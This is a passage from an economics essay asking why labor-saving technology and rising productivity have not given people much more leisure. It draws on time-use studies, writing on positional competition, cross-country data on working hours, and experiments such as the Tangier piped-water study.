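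The Swedish economist Staffan Linder was more troubled by what rising productivity does to free time. In *The Increasing Scarcity of Time* (1970), a chapter of his book *The Harried Leisure Class*, he argued that economic growth leads people to use more goods and spend less time with each. Godbey (2003), in a review of the book, stresses that Linder expected people to feel rushed, not to work longer. An hour of work would produce more than before, so people would try to get more out of an hour of leisure too. They might play squash instead of tennis because a game is shorter, or eat dinner in front of the television. They would spend less time on singing and political debate, which are hard to speed up.

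Becker's *Nobel Lecture* explains that people in rich countries have far more goods than they used to but still only 24 hours a day to use them, so each hour becomes more valuable.

Wajcman's *Pressed for Time* reports that the share of Americans who said they always felt rushed rose from 25 percent in 1965 to 35 percent forty years later. Over the same period, men's leisure grew somewhat, even by the low estimates.

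*Stressed Out on Four Continents* (Hamermesh and Lee, 2007) tested the economic explanation with data from Australia, Germany, the United States and South Korea on time stress, the feeling of not having enough time to finish everything. People who work long hours, whether at a job or on chores they cannot avoid, should feel more of it. The theory also predicts more time stress in households with higher earning power, even if they work no longer than others, because they can afford more things to do in the same number of hours. The data supported this prediction. High earners may also have more demanding jobs, so this does not prove that a raise would make the same person feel more rushed. But the pattern appeared in four quite different countries, and it is hard to explain if people feel rushed only because they work long hours.

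### When doing more is a gain

A person can feel short of time and still be better off. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom Conversable Economist's *When the Time Price of Leisure Rises* (2023) quotes, argues that people who give up slow pleasures as their pay rises are making the best choice for themselves. A similar argument applies to the family that bought electric laundry equipment and went from one load a week to three and a half:

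1. The family could have gone on doing one load a week and kept about six hours for anything else.
2. It does three and a half loads instead and has no time left over.
3. It chooses what is best for it.

The family could have kept washing one load and had six free hours, which would have been better than the old arrangement. Since it chose to wash more instead, the extra laundry must be worth at least as much to it as the six hours. So the family has gained from the equipment, even though it spends as long on laundry as before. The argument still holds when the family has to pay for the equipment, because it chose to do that too.

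The reasoning is sound only under several conditions, the first of which is that people choose freely. Ramey's model treats the household as one decision maker, which is reasonable for predicting hours but not for judging who benefits. If a husband expects a fresh shirt every day and his wife does the washing, he may get the clean shirts while she gets no free time. At work, employers partly control people's hours. Becker points out that workers can eventually look for another job, but that helps only if other employers offer different hours. The old option must also still be available. Grocery delivery, for example, was no longer an option once cars had spread.

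People also have to predict correctly what will satisfy them. Living Economics' *The Harried Leisure Class* gives the example of people who buy a swimming pool and find that cleaning it leaves them little time to swim. Becker noted that even impulsive households and those ruled by habit tend to buy less of whatever becomes more expensive, so people can respond to prices as economists expect without choosing well. A family's decision to do more laundry when it gets easier is therefore weak evidence that the extra laundry is good for it.

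Even someone who knows what would be good for her may lack the self-control to do it. Suppose a woman wants to read the news once a day, and did so when she had to walk to a newsstand. Now she checks it thirty times a day on her phone and regrets it every evening. Her revealed preference is for thirty checks, but her reflective preference, meaning what she would want after thinking it over with the relevant information, is for one. She may be worse off without the limit the walk imposed, even though she could still go to the newsstand.

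Finally, her choice must not harm other people. Becker observed that anyone who joins a queue makes the people who arrive later wait longer, and that nobody receives the time they lose. Suppose a bakery has 200 subsidized loaves a day, and people are willing to give up about an hour for one. If the trip takes 40 minutes, the queue will grow until the wait is about 20 minutes. If a new bus then cuts the trip to 20 minutes, more people will come and the wait will grow to about 40. Each buyer still spends about an hour to get a loaf, and there are still only 200 loaves. Unlike the family with three and a half loads of clean laundry, the town gains nothing from the time saved on the trip. Competition over rank can have the same result, since only one family on a street can have the whitest sheets.

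## Why do standards rise, and are higher standards worth the time?

When a chore gets faster, people often raise their standards, expecting more or better results from themselves or others. Whether the extra work is worth the time depends partly on why the standards rose. People may value the better result, be competing for rank, or be doing what others have come to expect.

| Reason | Example | Test |
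|---|---|---|
| People value the better result | Boiling a baby's milk | Would a family still do it if nobody else did? |
| People compete for rank | Wearing an expensive suit to a job interview | Does the benefit disappear once everyone does it? |
| Others come to expect it | Answering an email within the hour | Would people stop if they knew that nobody minded? |

Several reasons can apply at once. A clean house may protect children from disease, impress the neighbors and spare the owner their disapproval.

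### Germs, vitamins and housework

Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, attributes the long hours of housework that Cowan described partly to what families learned about disease, which gave housewives more to do. In the mid-1800s, statisticians showed that dirt and disease went together, though they did not know why. Germ theory explained the link after 1865, and between 1880 and 1900 researchers discovered about one disease-causing organism a year. Around the time of the First World War, nutrition scientists linked rickets, scurvy and pellagra to poor diet.

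Families also had to hear about the discoveries and believe them. A British ladies' association handed out 1.5 million tracts on health and child care between 1857 and 1881, and by 1911 most English schoolgirls took classes in domestic science. In 1927 American soap makers set up a Cleanliness Institute, which gave schools storybooks and free samples and warned that microbes were everywhere.

Mokyr describes the result as a choice between housework and leisure. In simplified form, a housewife keeps working until

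v × g × b + d = l

Here v is the value she puts on her family's health, and g is how much another hour of housework really improves it. b is her belief in that effect, which is 0 if she sees no connection, 1 if she is right about it and more than 1 if she exaggerates it. d is any other pleasure or displeasure from the hour, and l is the value of an hour of leisure. When b rises, another hour of housework becomes worth more to her than an hour of leisure, so she does more housework until her remaining leisure is valuable enough to make the two equal again.

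Standards can rise without any change in machines. Daminger notes that nobody has proved a causal connection between the spread of appliances and the growing awareness of cleanliness. If housewives would have cleaned more anyway, appliances kept their hours from rising, and comparing their hours before and after would miss that benefit.

The diaries show a small fall in housewives' hours before 1965, and Ramey attributes part of it to their better education. This fits poorly with Mokyr's argument, because girls learned about hygiene at school. Better-educated women may have done less housework because they could more often afford hired help.

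British infant mortality fell by more than two-thirds between 1899 and 1942, before antibiotics were widely available. Mokyr has no doubt that housework, together with purchases such as healthier food, was a major cause of the fall in deaths after 1870. Mokyr and Stein give the people who made household decisions much of the credit for longer lives, alongside scientists, doctors and civil servants.

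It is much harder to say how much of the gain came from housework itself. Cities were building sewers and cleaning their water supplies in the same period, and cholera and typhoid spread through water. Better-educated people were healthier, which may reflect better hygiene at home, but they also tended to have more money. Mokyr admits that historians do not know how much an hour of scrubbing did for a family's health.

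He suspects that women cleaned more than they needed to. Experts exaggerated the danger of household dust, and some housewives tried to sterilize their pots and pans when washing them would have been enough. In 1932 *Good Housekeeping* explained how to disinfect picture frames. When doctors could not cure most infections, it was reasonable for a worried mother to clean too much rather than too little. But by the 1960s, women with jobs did about 26 hours of housework a week and other women 55, with no known harm to the health of the employed women's families. Extra hours of housework probably add little to health today, though they may have added more before antibiotics.

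### Competing for rank

In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" for things that people want mainly because of how they compare with what others have. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, Frank (2008) gives the example of a suit, which looks nice only if it compares well with the suits around it. When some job candidates start wearing expensive tailored suits, the others look worse, although their own clothes have not changed.

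People compete with their time in the same way. Suppose two people want the same job, which is worth 20 hours of effort to each. Each can spend either 5 or 10 hours on the application. Whoever spends more time gets the job. If they spend the same amount, each has an even chance, which is worth 10 hours on average. The table shows what the first applicant gains after subtracting the time spent.

| | Rival spends 5 hours | Rival spends 10 hours |
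|---|---|---|
| Applicant spends 5 hours | 5 | −5 |
| Applicant spends 10 hours | 10 | 0 |

Each rival does better by spending 10 hours, whatever the other does. So both spend 10 hours and gain nothing on average, though each would have gained 5 if both had spent 5.

Now suppose a new tool, perhaps an AI system that drafts applications, halves the time any given amount of effort takes. The application that took 10 hours now takes 5, and if both applicants stopped there, each would gain 5. But in 10 hours they can now put in twice the old maximum effort. If only one of them did, that applicant would be sure to get the job and would gain 10. So both do, and again neither gains anything.

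The applicants would keep the time saved if something stopped them from doing more, such as a strict limit on how much the employer will read. The example also assumes that the extra effort has no other use. If the applicants learn something while preparing, or the employer makes a better choice, some of the time is well spent.

*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) describes a similar contest in large law firms. The partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote associates who will work very hard, and they look at the hours each associate has billed. As a result, associates work inefficiently long hours. Faster legal software would not necessarily shorten their week, because long hours help them get promoted.

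The waste depends on what people compare. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that people get into spending races because they care more about rank in some areas of life than in others. If they compare houses more than free time, for example, they will work too much to buy bigger houses. Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, object that Frank's case depends on several assumptions, including that people care much less about rank in leisure than in other things. They also argue that existing mechanisms already reduce the waste, so the case for government action is weaker than he thinks. Besides causing envy, one person's spending can impose large economic costs on others that they cannot easily avoid, as Frank points out in *Are Positional Externalities Different?*.

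### Parents and the race for college

American parents began spending much more time on child care in the mid-1990s, even though families had been getting smaller. *The Rug Rat Race* (Ramey and Ramey, 2010) combined 13 time-diary surveys from 1965 to 2008 and found that mothers with a college degree increased their child care by more than 9 hours a week, and other mothers by more than 4. College-educated mothers had 10 fewer hours of free time a week in 2008 than in 1985, counting sleep and personal care as free time. At market wages, the extra time parents spent on child care was worth more than $300 billion a year.

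Ramey and Ramey think that competition for college places caused much of the increase. Between 1990 and 2005, the number of new high school graduates going to college rose by 30 percent, but ten elite universities increased their first-year enrollment by less than 13 percent. They argue that parents responded by spending more time on schoolwork, sports and other activities that might help with admission. The extra hours could not get more children into these colleges, because parents' efforts did not change the number of places.

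Their best evidence comes from Canada, where universities are more equal in prestige than in the United States and extracurricular activities do not count toward admission. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, college-educated mothers in the United States increased their time on child care by almost 9 hours a week. Those in Canada increased theirs by 1 hour, though the Canadian figures also include care of adults. Mothers without degrees increased theirs by 4 to 5 hours in both countries.

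Ramey and Ramey also tested other explanations:

- Higher incomes would account for at most about 0.6 hours a week of the increase since 1975.
- Fear of crime does not fit the timing. Violent crime fell after 1991, and parents in 2007 worried less about accidents and kidnapping than parents had in 1987.
- Flexible jobs cannot be the main cause, because the largest increase since 1975, about 16 hours a week, was among college-educated mothers who had no job.
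- Parents do not seem to have come to enjoy basic child care more. People rated it above housework in 1985, but women rated it below housework in 2005.

The economists who commented on the paper accepted the trend but doubted the paper's explanation for it. Erik Hurst pointed out that college-educated mothers spent 9.4 more hours a week on childcare than other mothers when their youngest child was under 5, but only 1 hour more when the youngest was a teenager. If parents were racing to get their children into college, the gap should arguably have been larger in the years just before college. Ramey and Ramey answer that parents with a small child may be spending some of that time on older siblings. In surveys up to 2000, care of older children grew the most.

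Daniel Sacks and Betsey Stevenson estimated how large the effect of competition could be. Mothers do more child care in states where competition for college is stronger. If the same relationship holds over time, the increase in competition between 1992 and 2004 would have added only about half an hour of child care a week. This estimate may be too low, because parents in every state compete for the same famous colleges, which a comparison between states would miss. Still, competition probably explains only part of the trend.

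Sacks and Stevenson suggest that many parents value the time. Play, which parents have always enjoyed, accounts for about a quarter of the increase. College-educated parents spend 4.6 hours a week looking after children with their spouse, while other parents spend 2.5. If the goal were college admission, there would be little reason for both parents to be there. Parents may also be teaching their children skills and habits that would be useful even if every other child had them too.

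Sacks and Stevenson offer a possible reason why the increase was sudden. Children are safer in a large group, so when many of them play in the park, their parents do not have to stay and watch. Once enough parents keep their children with them, the few children left in the park are less safe, and their parents have to supervise them too. This raises the standard for all parents, even though none of them are competing for rank.

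### What other people expect

Parents could sometimes send a child to practice by taxi, but many say that other parents would disapprove. Office workers feel similar pressure to answer email quickly. According to one 2013 estimate, 76 percent of employees usually reply within an hour.

Giurge and Bohns (2021), in *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!*, ran eight experiments with 4,004 people to test whether senders expect replies as quickly as receivers think they do. In one, they randomly assigned employees in Spain to think about non-urgent work emails they had either received or sent outside working hours. On a scale from 1 to 7, receivers rated the sender's wish for an immediate reply at 3.64, while senders rated their own at 2.63. Other participants showed a similar gap when they imagined emails sent in the evening or on a weekend.

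Since nearly everyone both sends and receives email, people seem to assume others are less patient than themselves. Senders might also understate how impatient they are. In one experiment, neutral observers gave answers between those of senders and receivers, but receivers appeared to be further off.

The mistake may also make work more stressful. Receivers who thought that senders wanted quick replies reported more stress, but the Spanish employees had answered the stress questions before they thought about the emails, so this result is only a correlation. In later experiments, people who imagined receiving a non-urgent email outside working hours found it more stressful than senders predicted.

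A short note from the sender saying the email was not urgent reduced the gap. This suggests that people can lower a standard fairly easily when it rests on a misunderstanding. But if most people answer within an hour, senders may get used to it and start to wonder about anyone who takes a day, and then the standard would no longer rest on a misunderstanding.

These experiments measured what people thought, not how quickly they replied, and they covered only email. Messaging apps may create more pressure, since many show the sender when someone has read a message.

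### Would people accept less if everyone else did?

A practical way to judge a higher standard is to ask people whether they would accept the lower one if everyone else did. A mother who boils her baby's milk would say no, because unsafe milk would be just as dangerous if her neighbors stopped boiling theirs. The two job applicants should say yes, since each would save 5 hours and have the same chance of getting the job. Parents might agree to give up a third sport but not a bedtime story, so the question works better for particular activities than for child care as a whole.

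The answers show what people want, but people can be wrong about what a standard achieves. A housewife who thought that germs on her pans could kill her children would have kept sterilizing them no matter what her neighbors did.

A general agreement to do less can also leave some people worse off. *Cardinal Sins?* models status competition in which people mostly spend more than they would if they did not care about status. Yet in this model, the rich can lose when everyone moves to the level of spending that is best for society as a whole.

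Even when everyone would prefer the lower standard, one person may be unable to adopt it alone. An applicant who spends 5 hours while a rival spends 10 loses the job. In *Should regulators care that we buy so many things*, a 2024 reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Frank quotes Sunstein's view that people need collective action to get rid of goods they buy but wish did not exist. Frank considers the loss small when everyone in a crowd stands up to see better, but he thinks similar problems, such as unsafe workplaces, do much more harm. Some groups can solve the problem themselves. A team can decide in one meeting that nobody has to answer email on weekends, but parents competing for college places would need an agreement with thousands of strangers.

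## Did rising productivity give people more leisure?

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that better technology would give people far more free time, though he admitted that they might never satisfy their wish to outdo one another. He expected living standards in "progressive countries" to rise four- to eightfold within a century. Capital growing by 2 percent a year would multiply seven and a half times in a hundred years, and he thought technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 percent a year. He expected the unemployment caused by new machines to be temporary.

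He distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, from relative needs, which are for things that make people feel superior to others. Relative needs might be insatiable, he wrote, because they grow as everyone gets richer. But he thought people would meet their absolute needs sooner than they expected and would then prefer to spend their energy on something other than making money. They would share the remaining work as widely as possible, perhaps in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week, because most people would still want a little work to do.

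Keynes worried more about how people would fill their free time. He described wealthy wives in England and the United States who no longer had to cook and clean, and who had nervous breakdowns because they could find nothing more amusing to do.

His productivity forecast was good. Ramey and Francis calculate that by the early 2000s, American workers produced 5.6 times as much per hour as in 1930. Over the same period, the average American's leisure rose by 3 percent.

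### Shorter workweeks, but more people working

American workers averaged 53 hours a week in 1900 and less than 38 in 2005. Progress toward Keynes's forecast was smaller than this decline suggests, because a larger share of the population had joined the labor force. Averaged over everyone aged 14 and over, with or without a job, paid work fell only from 27.7 hours a week to 23.0.

Some historians have estimated a much larger decline because they started from factory schedules. In 1900, factories employed only a fifth of American workers and scheduled longer hours than most other employers. Farm workers averaged 46 hours a week that year and government employees 36.

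Among people aged 25 to 54, total work hardly changed. The table shows Ramey and Francis's estimates in hours per week.

| Ages 25–54 | Men, 1900 | Men, 2005 | Women, 1900 | Women, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market work | 49.4 | 36.8 | 7.9 | 26.1 |
| Home production | 3.7 | 17.3 | 50.4 | 31.1 |
| Total | 53.1 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 57.2 |

Men gave up about 13 hours of paid work and took on 14 hours of housework, while women did roughly the reverse. The drop in men's paid work, or the even larger drop in women's housework, would look like a large gain in free time if counted alone.

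The next table gives the weekly leisure of each age group.

| Age | 1900 | 1930 | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–17 | 49.0 | 52.6 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| 18–24 | 37.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 | 42.6 |
| 25–54 | 32.5 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 32.2 |
| 55–64 | 37.4 | 40.0 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| 65 and over | 47.9 | 51.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| All aged 14 and over | 36.9 | 39.5 | 44.3 | 40.6 |

People aged 25 to 54 had gained nearly five hours of leisure a week by 1980 but lost them again by 2005. Women's paid work rose by six hours a week in those 25 years, while men's hardly changed. Young adults kept their five-hour gain. They did 8.5 fewer hours of paid work than in 1900 but spent 7 more hours studying, so most of their extra leisure came from doing less housework.

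People over 65 gained by far the most leisure, about 14 hours a week. Men of that age averaged 34 hours of paid work a week in 1900 and 6 in 2005. They spent about half of the time this freed on housework. The early figures for this group are rough, since nobody studied how older people spent their time before 1975.

Because Americans now live longer, their total leisure over a lifetime has grown much more than their weekly leisure. A 14-year-old born in 1890 could expect to live another 47 years and have about 96,000 hours of leisure. A 14-year-old born in 2000 could expect another 64 years and 143,000 hours, assuming that leisure at each age stays as it was in 2005. Ramey and Francis attribute virtually all of this increase to the extra years. If average weekly leisure had stayed at 39 hours, the extra years would account for about three-quarters of the increase. The average rose to 43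 hours, partly because more people reached old age, when they have the most free time.

The estimates of weekly leisure in 1900 could be wrong by several hours. When Ramey and Francis made extreme assumptions that reduced early leisure, their figures for the first decades of the century fell by three hours a week. They think equally extreme opposite assumptions would raise the 1900 figure by at least two. The average gain in weekly leisure since 1900 could therefore be from about two hours to seven. Even seven hours would be a small gain for a century in which productivity rose ninefold.

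### Why estimates since 1965 disagree

Aguiar and Hurst were more optimistic. They found that between 1965 and 2003, leisure rose by 6 to 9 hours a week for men and 4 to 8 for women. Their later starting date does not explain the difference for people aged 25 to 54, even though housework fell fastest in the ten years after 1965. In Ramey and Francis's figures, that group had about two hours more leisure in the 1960s than in 2005.

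Studies disagree partly because they classify child care differently. In a 2006 version of their paper, Aguiar and Hurst reported several measures of leisure, all adjusted for changes in age, education and the share of people with children. The narrowest covered entertainment, socializing, relaxation and hobbies, including play with children. By that measure, men gained 6.4 hours a week and women 3.8. A broader measure, which added sleep, meals, personal care and all other child care, showed gains of 7.9 hours for men and 6.0 for women. Ramey and Francis count basic child care as work, so by their measure a parent who spends more time on it has less leisure.

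Aguiar and Hurst were also unsure how much child care had really increased. The people who ran the 2003 survey made a special effort to record child care, so they may have included activities that earlier surveys had put in other categories. Aguiar and Hurst checked the increase against diaries that children had kept in 1997 and 2002. The diaries showed parents spending at most half an hour more a week with their children, a much smaller increase than in the adult surveys. The same doubt applies to part of the growth in child care that Ramey and Ramey attributed to competition for college.

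The studies also differ on paid work. Aguiar and Hurst found that men's time at work, broadly measured to include commuting and breaks, fell by 11.6 hours a week. Only about 6.4 of those hours were work itself, and most of the rest were breaks, so Ramey's correction for lunch breaks affects a large part of the gain in leisure they found for men. Ramey and Francis also took paid hours from the government's labor force survey, while Aguiar and Hurst used diaries, which are usually more accurate. This favors Aguiar and Hurst.

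Both sides could agree that some people gained much more leisure than others. In 1965, Americans with and without education beyond high school had about the same leisure. By 2003, less educated men worked 14.4 fewer hours a week, and more educated men 8.5 fewer. Less educated women did 3.5 more hours of paid work a week, and more educated women 8.2 more. So the people whose wages grew fastest gained the least free time. Aguiar and Hurst call this a puzzle for the idea that people take more leisure as they get richer.

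Much of this extra leisure went to people without jobs. By the broad measure, men with jobs gained only 3.8 hours, compared with 7.9 for all men. The 1965 survey chose households partly by whether someone in them had been employed, and Aguiar and Hurst's sample from it included only 17 men without work. The sample therefore probably understates men's leisure in 1965 and exaggerates their gain since then.

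### Working hours in other countries

The decline in paid work is easier to see over a longer period and in more countries. According to a study summarized by the World Inequality Database (2025), working hours around the world fell by about a third between 1800 and 2025, from 3,200 hours a year to 2,100. Our World in Data, drawing on research by Huberman and Minns, reports that workers in the countries that industrialized early also got more vacation days and public holidays between 1870 and 2000.

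Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, estimate that hours worked per person have fallen by a little less than 0.5 percent a year, both historically and across countries. At that rate, hours fall by about half over 150 years. They explain the decline by assuming that the income effect of higher pay is slightly stronger than the substitution effect, so people take a small part of each raise as free time.

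The United States after the Second World War is the main exception to the decline in working hours. In France and Germany, hours fell by about 1 percent a year after the war. Krusell (2016), in *How much will you work in the future?*, suggests several reasons why American hours stopped falling around 1980. The Reagan administration cut taxes and benefits, more women took jobs, and the baby boomers reached the ages at which people work most. Most workers' wages also stagnated, so they had little extra income to let them work less.

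Krusell concludes that Keynes was right that working hours would fall but greatly overestimated how much. He expects today's 40-hour week to shrink to about 33 hours in 50 years. At the historical rate, it would take roughly two centuries to reach the 15 hours Keynes predicted.

A comparison of rich and poor countries also suggests that working hours respond only weakly to productivity. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2017) compared 49 countries whose surveys covered the whole year and counted hours in the same way, including unpaid work on family farms. Adults in the poorest third of countries worked an average of 28.5 hours a week, compared with 19.0 in the richest third. Adults worked about 10 percent less in countries where an hour of work produced twice as much. If the same relationship held over time, an eightfold rise in productivity would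 shorten a 40-hour week only to about 29 hours.

People in rich countries did not appear to make up the difference with housework. Among the fewer countries with suitable data, adults in the poorest third spent about 25 hours a week on cooking, cleaning, child care, shopping and fetching water and firewood, compared with 18 in the richest third.

*How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) offers less support for Keynes's prediction. Using surveys from 160 countries with 97 percent of the world's population, Gethin and Saez find that people aged 20 to 59 work about as much in rich countries as in poor ones. In many regions, as in the United States, women's growing employment has exactly offset the decline in men's hours. Teenagers and older people work less in richer countries, but once Gethin and Saez account for schooling and pensions, a country's income no longer predicts how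 much these groups work.

Gethin and Saez also find that adults of all ages work most in middle-income countries, while Bick and colleagues find the longest hours in the poorest ones. Gethin and Saez cover many more countries, but Bick and colleagues were stricter about which surveys they compared. Only 11 of Bick and colleagues' 49 countries were poor, and when they added 24 countries whose surveys covered only part of the year, the average for poor countries fell from 28.5 hours to 26.7. It is therefore uncertain how much the poorest people work.

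Researchers disagree about Keynes partly because they count different people, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Bick and colleagues also found that the gap in working hours was largest among older people. Adults over 55 worked 21.8 hours a week in poor countries and 7.6 in rich ones. Among people under 55, the middle-income and rich countries differed by less than half an hour a week.

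### Taxes, unions and holidays

Productivity can't be the only influence on working hours, because hours differ so much among rich countries. A permanent cultural difference probably doesn't explain the gap between Europe and the United States, since Europeans worked more than Americans as late as the 1960s. In the 1990s, Bell and Freeman found in *Why Do Americans and Germans Work Different Hours?* that the average American adult worked about 20 percent more than the average German. Two decades earlier, Germans had worked more than Americans and had been the ones who wanted more hours.

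Many economists blame taxes for the gap in working hours between the U.S. and Europe. If a worker earns 20 euros an hour, an hour off costs her 14 euros in take-home pay when the tax rate is 30 percent, but only 10 when it is 50 percent. Higher taxes therefore make free time cheaper. In *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe*, Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote object that most studies find people respond too weakly to taxes for this to explain much of the gap.

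"Work and Leisure in the United States and Europe: Why So Different?" attributes most of the gap in working hours to unions and labor regulations. Unions in declining European industries campaigned for shorter hours under the slogan "work less, work all," hoping to spread the remaining jobs among more people. The policies do not seem to have increased employment, but they may have made people want more time off. A vacation is worth more when friends and relatives are free at the same time, so longer vacations for some workers can make others want more time off, even if the rules don't cover them directly.

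Gethin and Saez's *Global Working Hours* supports this explanation. People aged 20 to 59 work less where labor taxes are high, but the relationship disappears after adjusting for limits on working hours and the share of workers with formal jobs. High-tax countries tend to have stricter limits and more formal jobs, so these influences are hard to separate completely. Still, the result is difficult to explain if taxes alone account for most of the difference in hours.

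Birinci, Karabarbounis and See (2026) report in *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?* that the gap has narrowed by about half since the 1990s. In their model, American hours fell after 2000 mainly because government health benefits for people without jobs grew. Other countries already had generous benefits that did not depend on employment, and their hours rose for several reasons, including higher wages. This is another case in which public policy seems to have affected how much leisure people took, though the conclusion depends on a model of how people choose whether to work.

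Income and institutions both affect working hours, and income can shape institutions. A poor country may be unable to afford public pensions or to keep its teenagers in school, and voters may demand longer vacations as they get richer. *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* fits a model to international data and attributes the shorter hours of rich countries mainly to rising income, and less to taxes and benefits. Higher productivity makes more free time possible, but laws, pensions and union agreements affect how much people take and at what age. They can also shorten everyone's hours at once, which a single employee usually cannot do, so that nobody loses a promotion to a colleague who stays late.

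### How far was Keynes wrong?

Full-time workers in the United States averaged 8.1 hours of work on the days they worked in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). The average for everyone aged 15 and over was 3.0 hours a day, which is close to Keynes's three-hour day. That average includes students and retired people, and it covers all seven days, so it comes to 21 hours a week. Keynes expected people to share the remaining work widely, but it is still concentrated in the middle of life.

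Leisure has the opposite pattern. People aged 35 to 44 had 3.9 hours of leisure and sports a day in 2025, and those aged 75 and over had 7.4. Employed adults living with a child under six had 3.2. The overall average was 5.2 hours, or about 36 a week, compared with 5.1 hours a day in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports in 2024* (2025). This small rise may not reflect a real change, especially since a government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks in the fall of 2025. The figures can't extend Ramey and Francis's series because the definitions differ. For example, the Bureau counts gardening and pet care as household activities, while Ramey and Francis count both as leisure.

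People spent half of this leisure watching television. Between 2015 and 2025, the time they spent socializing fell from 41 minutes a day to 35, while the time they spent playing games and using computers for leisure rose from 25 minutes to 37.

Keynes correctly predicted that productivity would grow enormously and that paid hours would fall, as they have in most rich countries. But he wrongly expected people to take most of the gain as time off during their working lives. Americans instead got more goods, longer schooling and many years of retirement. Competition for rank may be one reason, as he feared, but the stagnant wages of many American workers since the 1970s are a simpler one. People may also have wanted more comfort and better medical care for their own sake.

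Work may also have become less unpleasant. Ramey and Francis think office workers today probably like their jobs more than factory workers did in 1900. If so, workers benefited in a way that their hours don't measure, and they had less reason to want a shorter week.

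## Does getting time back, or getting richer, make people happier?

Statistics on working hours do not show how people feel about the time they gain. An experiment in Tangier, Morocco, offers better evidence because researchers randomly chose which households got help with a time-saving purchase.

### Piped water in Tangier

*Happiness on Tap* (Devoto, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied 845 low-income households that had no water connection of their own but could use free public taps. About 43 percent carried water home from the taps in containers, which took each of these households 7.2 hours a week. Most of the others used a hose or got water from a neighbor.

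The local water company offered interest-free loans for a connection, which cost between $540 and $1,340, but the paperwork was daunting. Early in 2008 the research team visited 434 households, chosen at random, to explain the loan and help them apply. By August, 69 percent of these households had a connection, compared with 10 percent of the other 411, who could apply on their own.

The piped water came from the same source as the water in the public taps, so its quality did not change. Households used more of it, but their children had diarrhea as often as before. Adults did no more paid work, and children spent no more time at school. People used the time they saved for leisure, such as watching television and seeing friends. The table shows their answers about five months after the taps were installed.

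| Answer | Not offered help | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| The household has enough water for bathing | 67% | 87% |
| The family disagrees about water | 16% | 5% |
| Friends, relatives or neighbors visited at least twice last week | 19% | 26% |
| My life is better than a year ago | 24% | 51% |
| My life satisfaction is at least 5 out of 10 | 69% | 75% |

The right-hand column includes households that turned the loan down, so it understates what a tap did for those who got one. The offer raised the share of households with a connection by about 62 percentage points, after statistical adjustments. If the offer affected people only by getting them a tap, having a tap made them about 43 percentage points (27 ÷ 0.62) more likely to say their lives had improved.

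The other measures of well-being changed much less. The difference in life satisfaction was small and could be due to chance. Devoto and colleagues also asked how often people had felt sad, worried or satisfied in the past week, and found no clear difference.

The average monthly water cost nearly doubled, from about $11 to $21, including the loan payments. Households were paying roughly 12 dirhams for each hour they saved, although the minimum wage was 9.6 dirhams an hour and most of them probably earned less. They may also have been paying to avoid arguments. Before they had taps, families argued about who should fetch the water and how to use it, and neighbors argued over shared bills. These disputes almost disappeared among those who got a connection.

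This was a favorable case for a labor-saving technology for several reasons. Fetching water was a burden that took many households hours every week. Once water came from a tap, using more of it took almost no extra time, so higher use offset little of the time saved. The families who paid for the taps also got the free time, and a tap was just as useful if the neighbors had one too. In fact, households in the comparison group were 18 percentage points more likely to buy a connection if someone living within 20 meters had been offered help.

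A tap also brought cleaner homes and fewer arguments, so the experiment does not isolate the value of time. The water company's parent, Veolia, helped fund the research, but the interviewers did not know the researchers were involved in the loan program.

### Paying other people to do chores

People in richer countries can buy free time by ordering takeout or hiring a cleaner. In 2017 the psychologist Ashley Whillans and colleagues published surveys of over 6,000 North Americans and Europeans. Those who paid for ways to save time were more satisfied with their lives than those who did not. In MPR News' *Need a happiness boost?* (2017), Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, puts the difference at almost a full point on a 10-point scale.

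People who hire cleaners may differ from other people in many ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 60 working adults in Vancouver. On two consecutive weekends, they gave each participant $40, once to spend on saving time and once to spend on a material purchase such as clothes, as they explain in the Los Angeles Times' *Want to be happier?* (2017). People reported being happier at the end of the day when they had bought time. In *Exchanging cents for seconds*, Whillans attributes part of the difference to feeling less rushed.

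The experiment was small and measured people's moods on the day they made a single purchase with someone else's money. Participants also knew which kind of purchase they had made. According to Harvard Magazine's *Cashing Out For Happiness*, the most popular way to save time was takeout food, which many people enjoy whether or not it saves them time. Whillans warns that people who regularly buy time can get used to it. She suggests they decide in advance to use the saved time for something they otherwise couldn't fit in.

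Later evidence is weaker. Lok and Dunn (2022), in *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, analyzed a survey of 15,545 Americans who had applied for loans from a financial company. About 47 percent of them bought time in a typical month, and they were happier than the rest by a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread. American ratings on a ladder from 0 to 10 typically have a standard deviation of about two points, so the difference would be about 0.2 points on that scale. This gap seems to be much smaller than the one Dunn described in 2017, though the comparison with the earlier surveys is rough because the questions were different.

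Within each income bracket, Lok and Dunn found no statistically significant difference in happiness between people who bought time and people who didn't. Each bracket contained fewer people than the full sample, which makes a small effect harder to detect. But richer people are both happier and more likely to buy time, so income probably explains part of the overall gap.

Whillans and West (2022), in *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*, ran the largest test of buying time, an experiment with working mothers in Kibera, a poor settlement in Nairobi. The women averaged about 40 hours of paid work and 41 hours of unpaid work a week. For three weeks, one group received vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, which the researchers expected to save them 3 to 7 hours a week. A second group received the same value in cash, and a third received nothing. The researchers published their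 predictions and method of analysis in advance.

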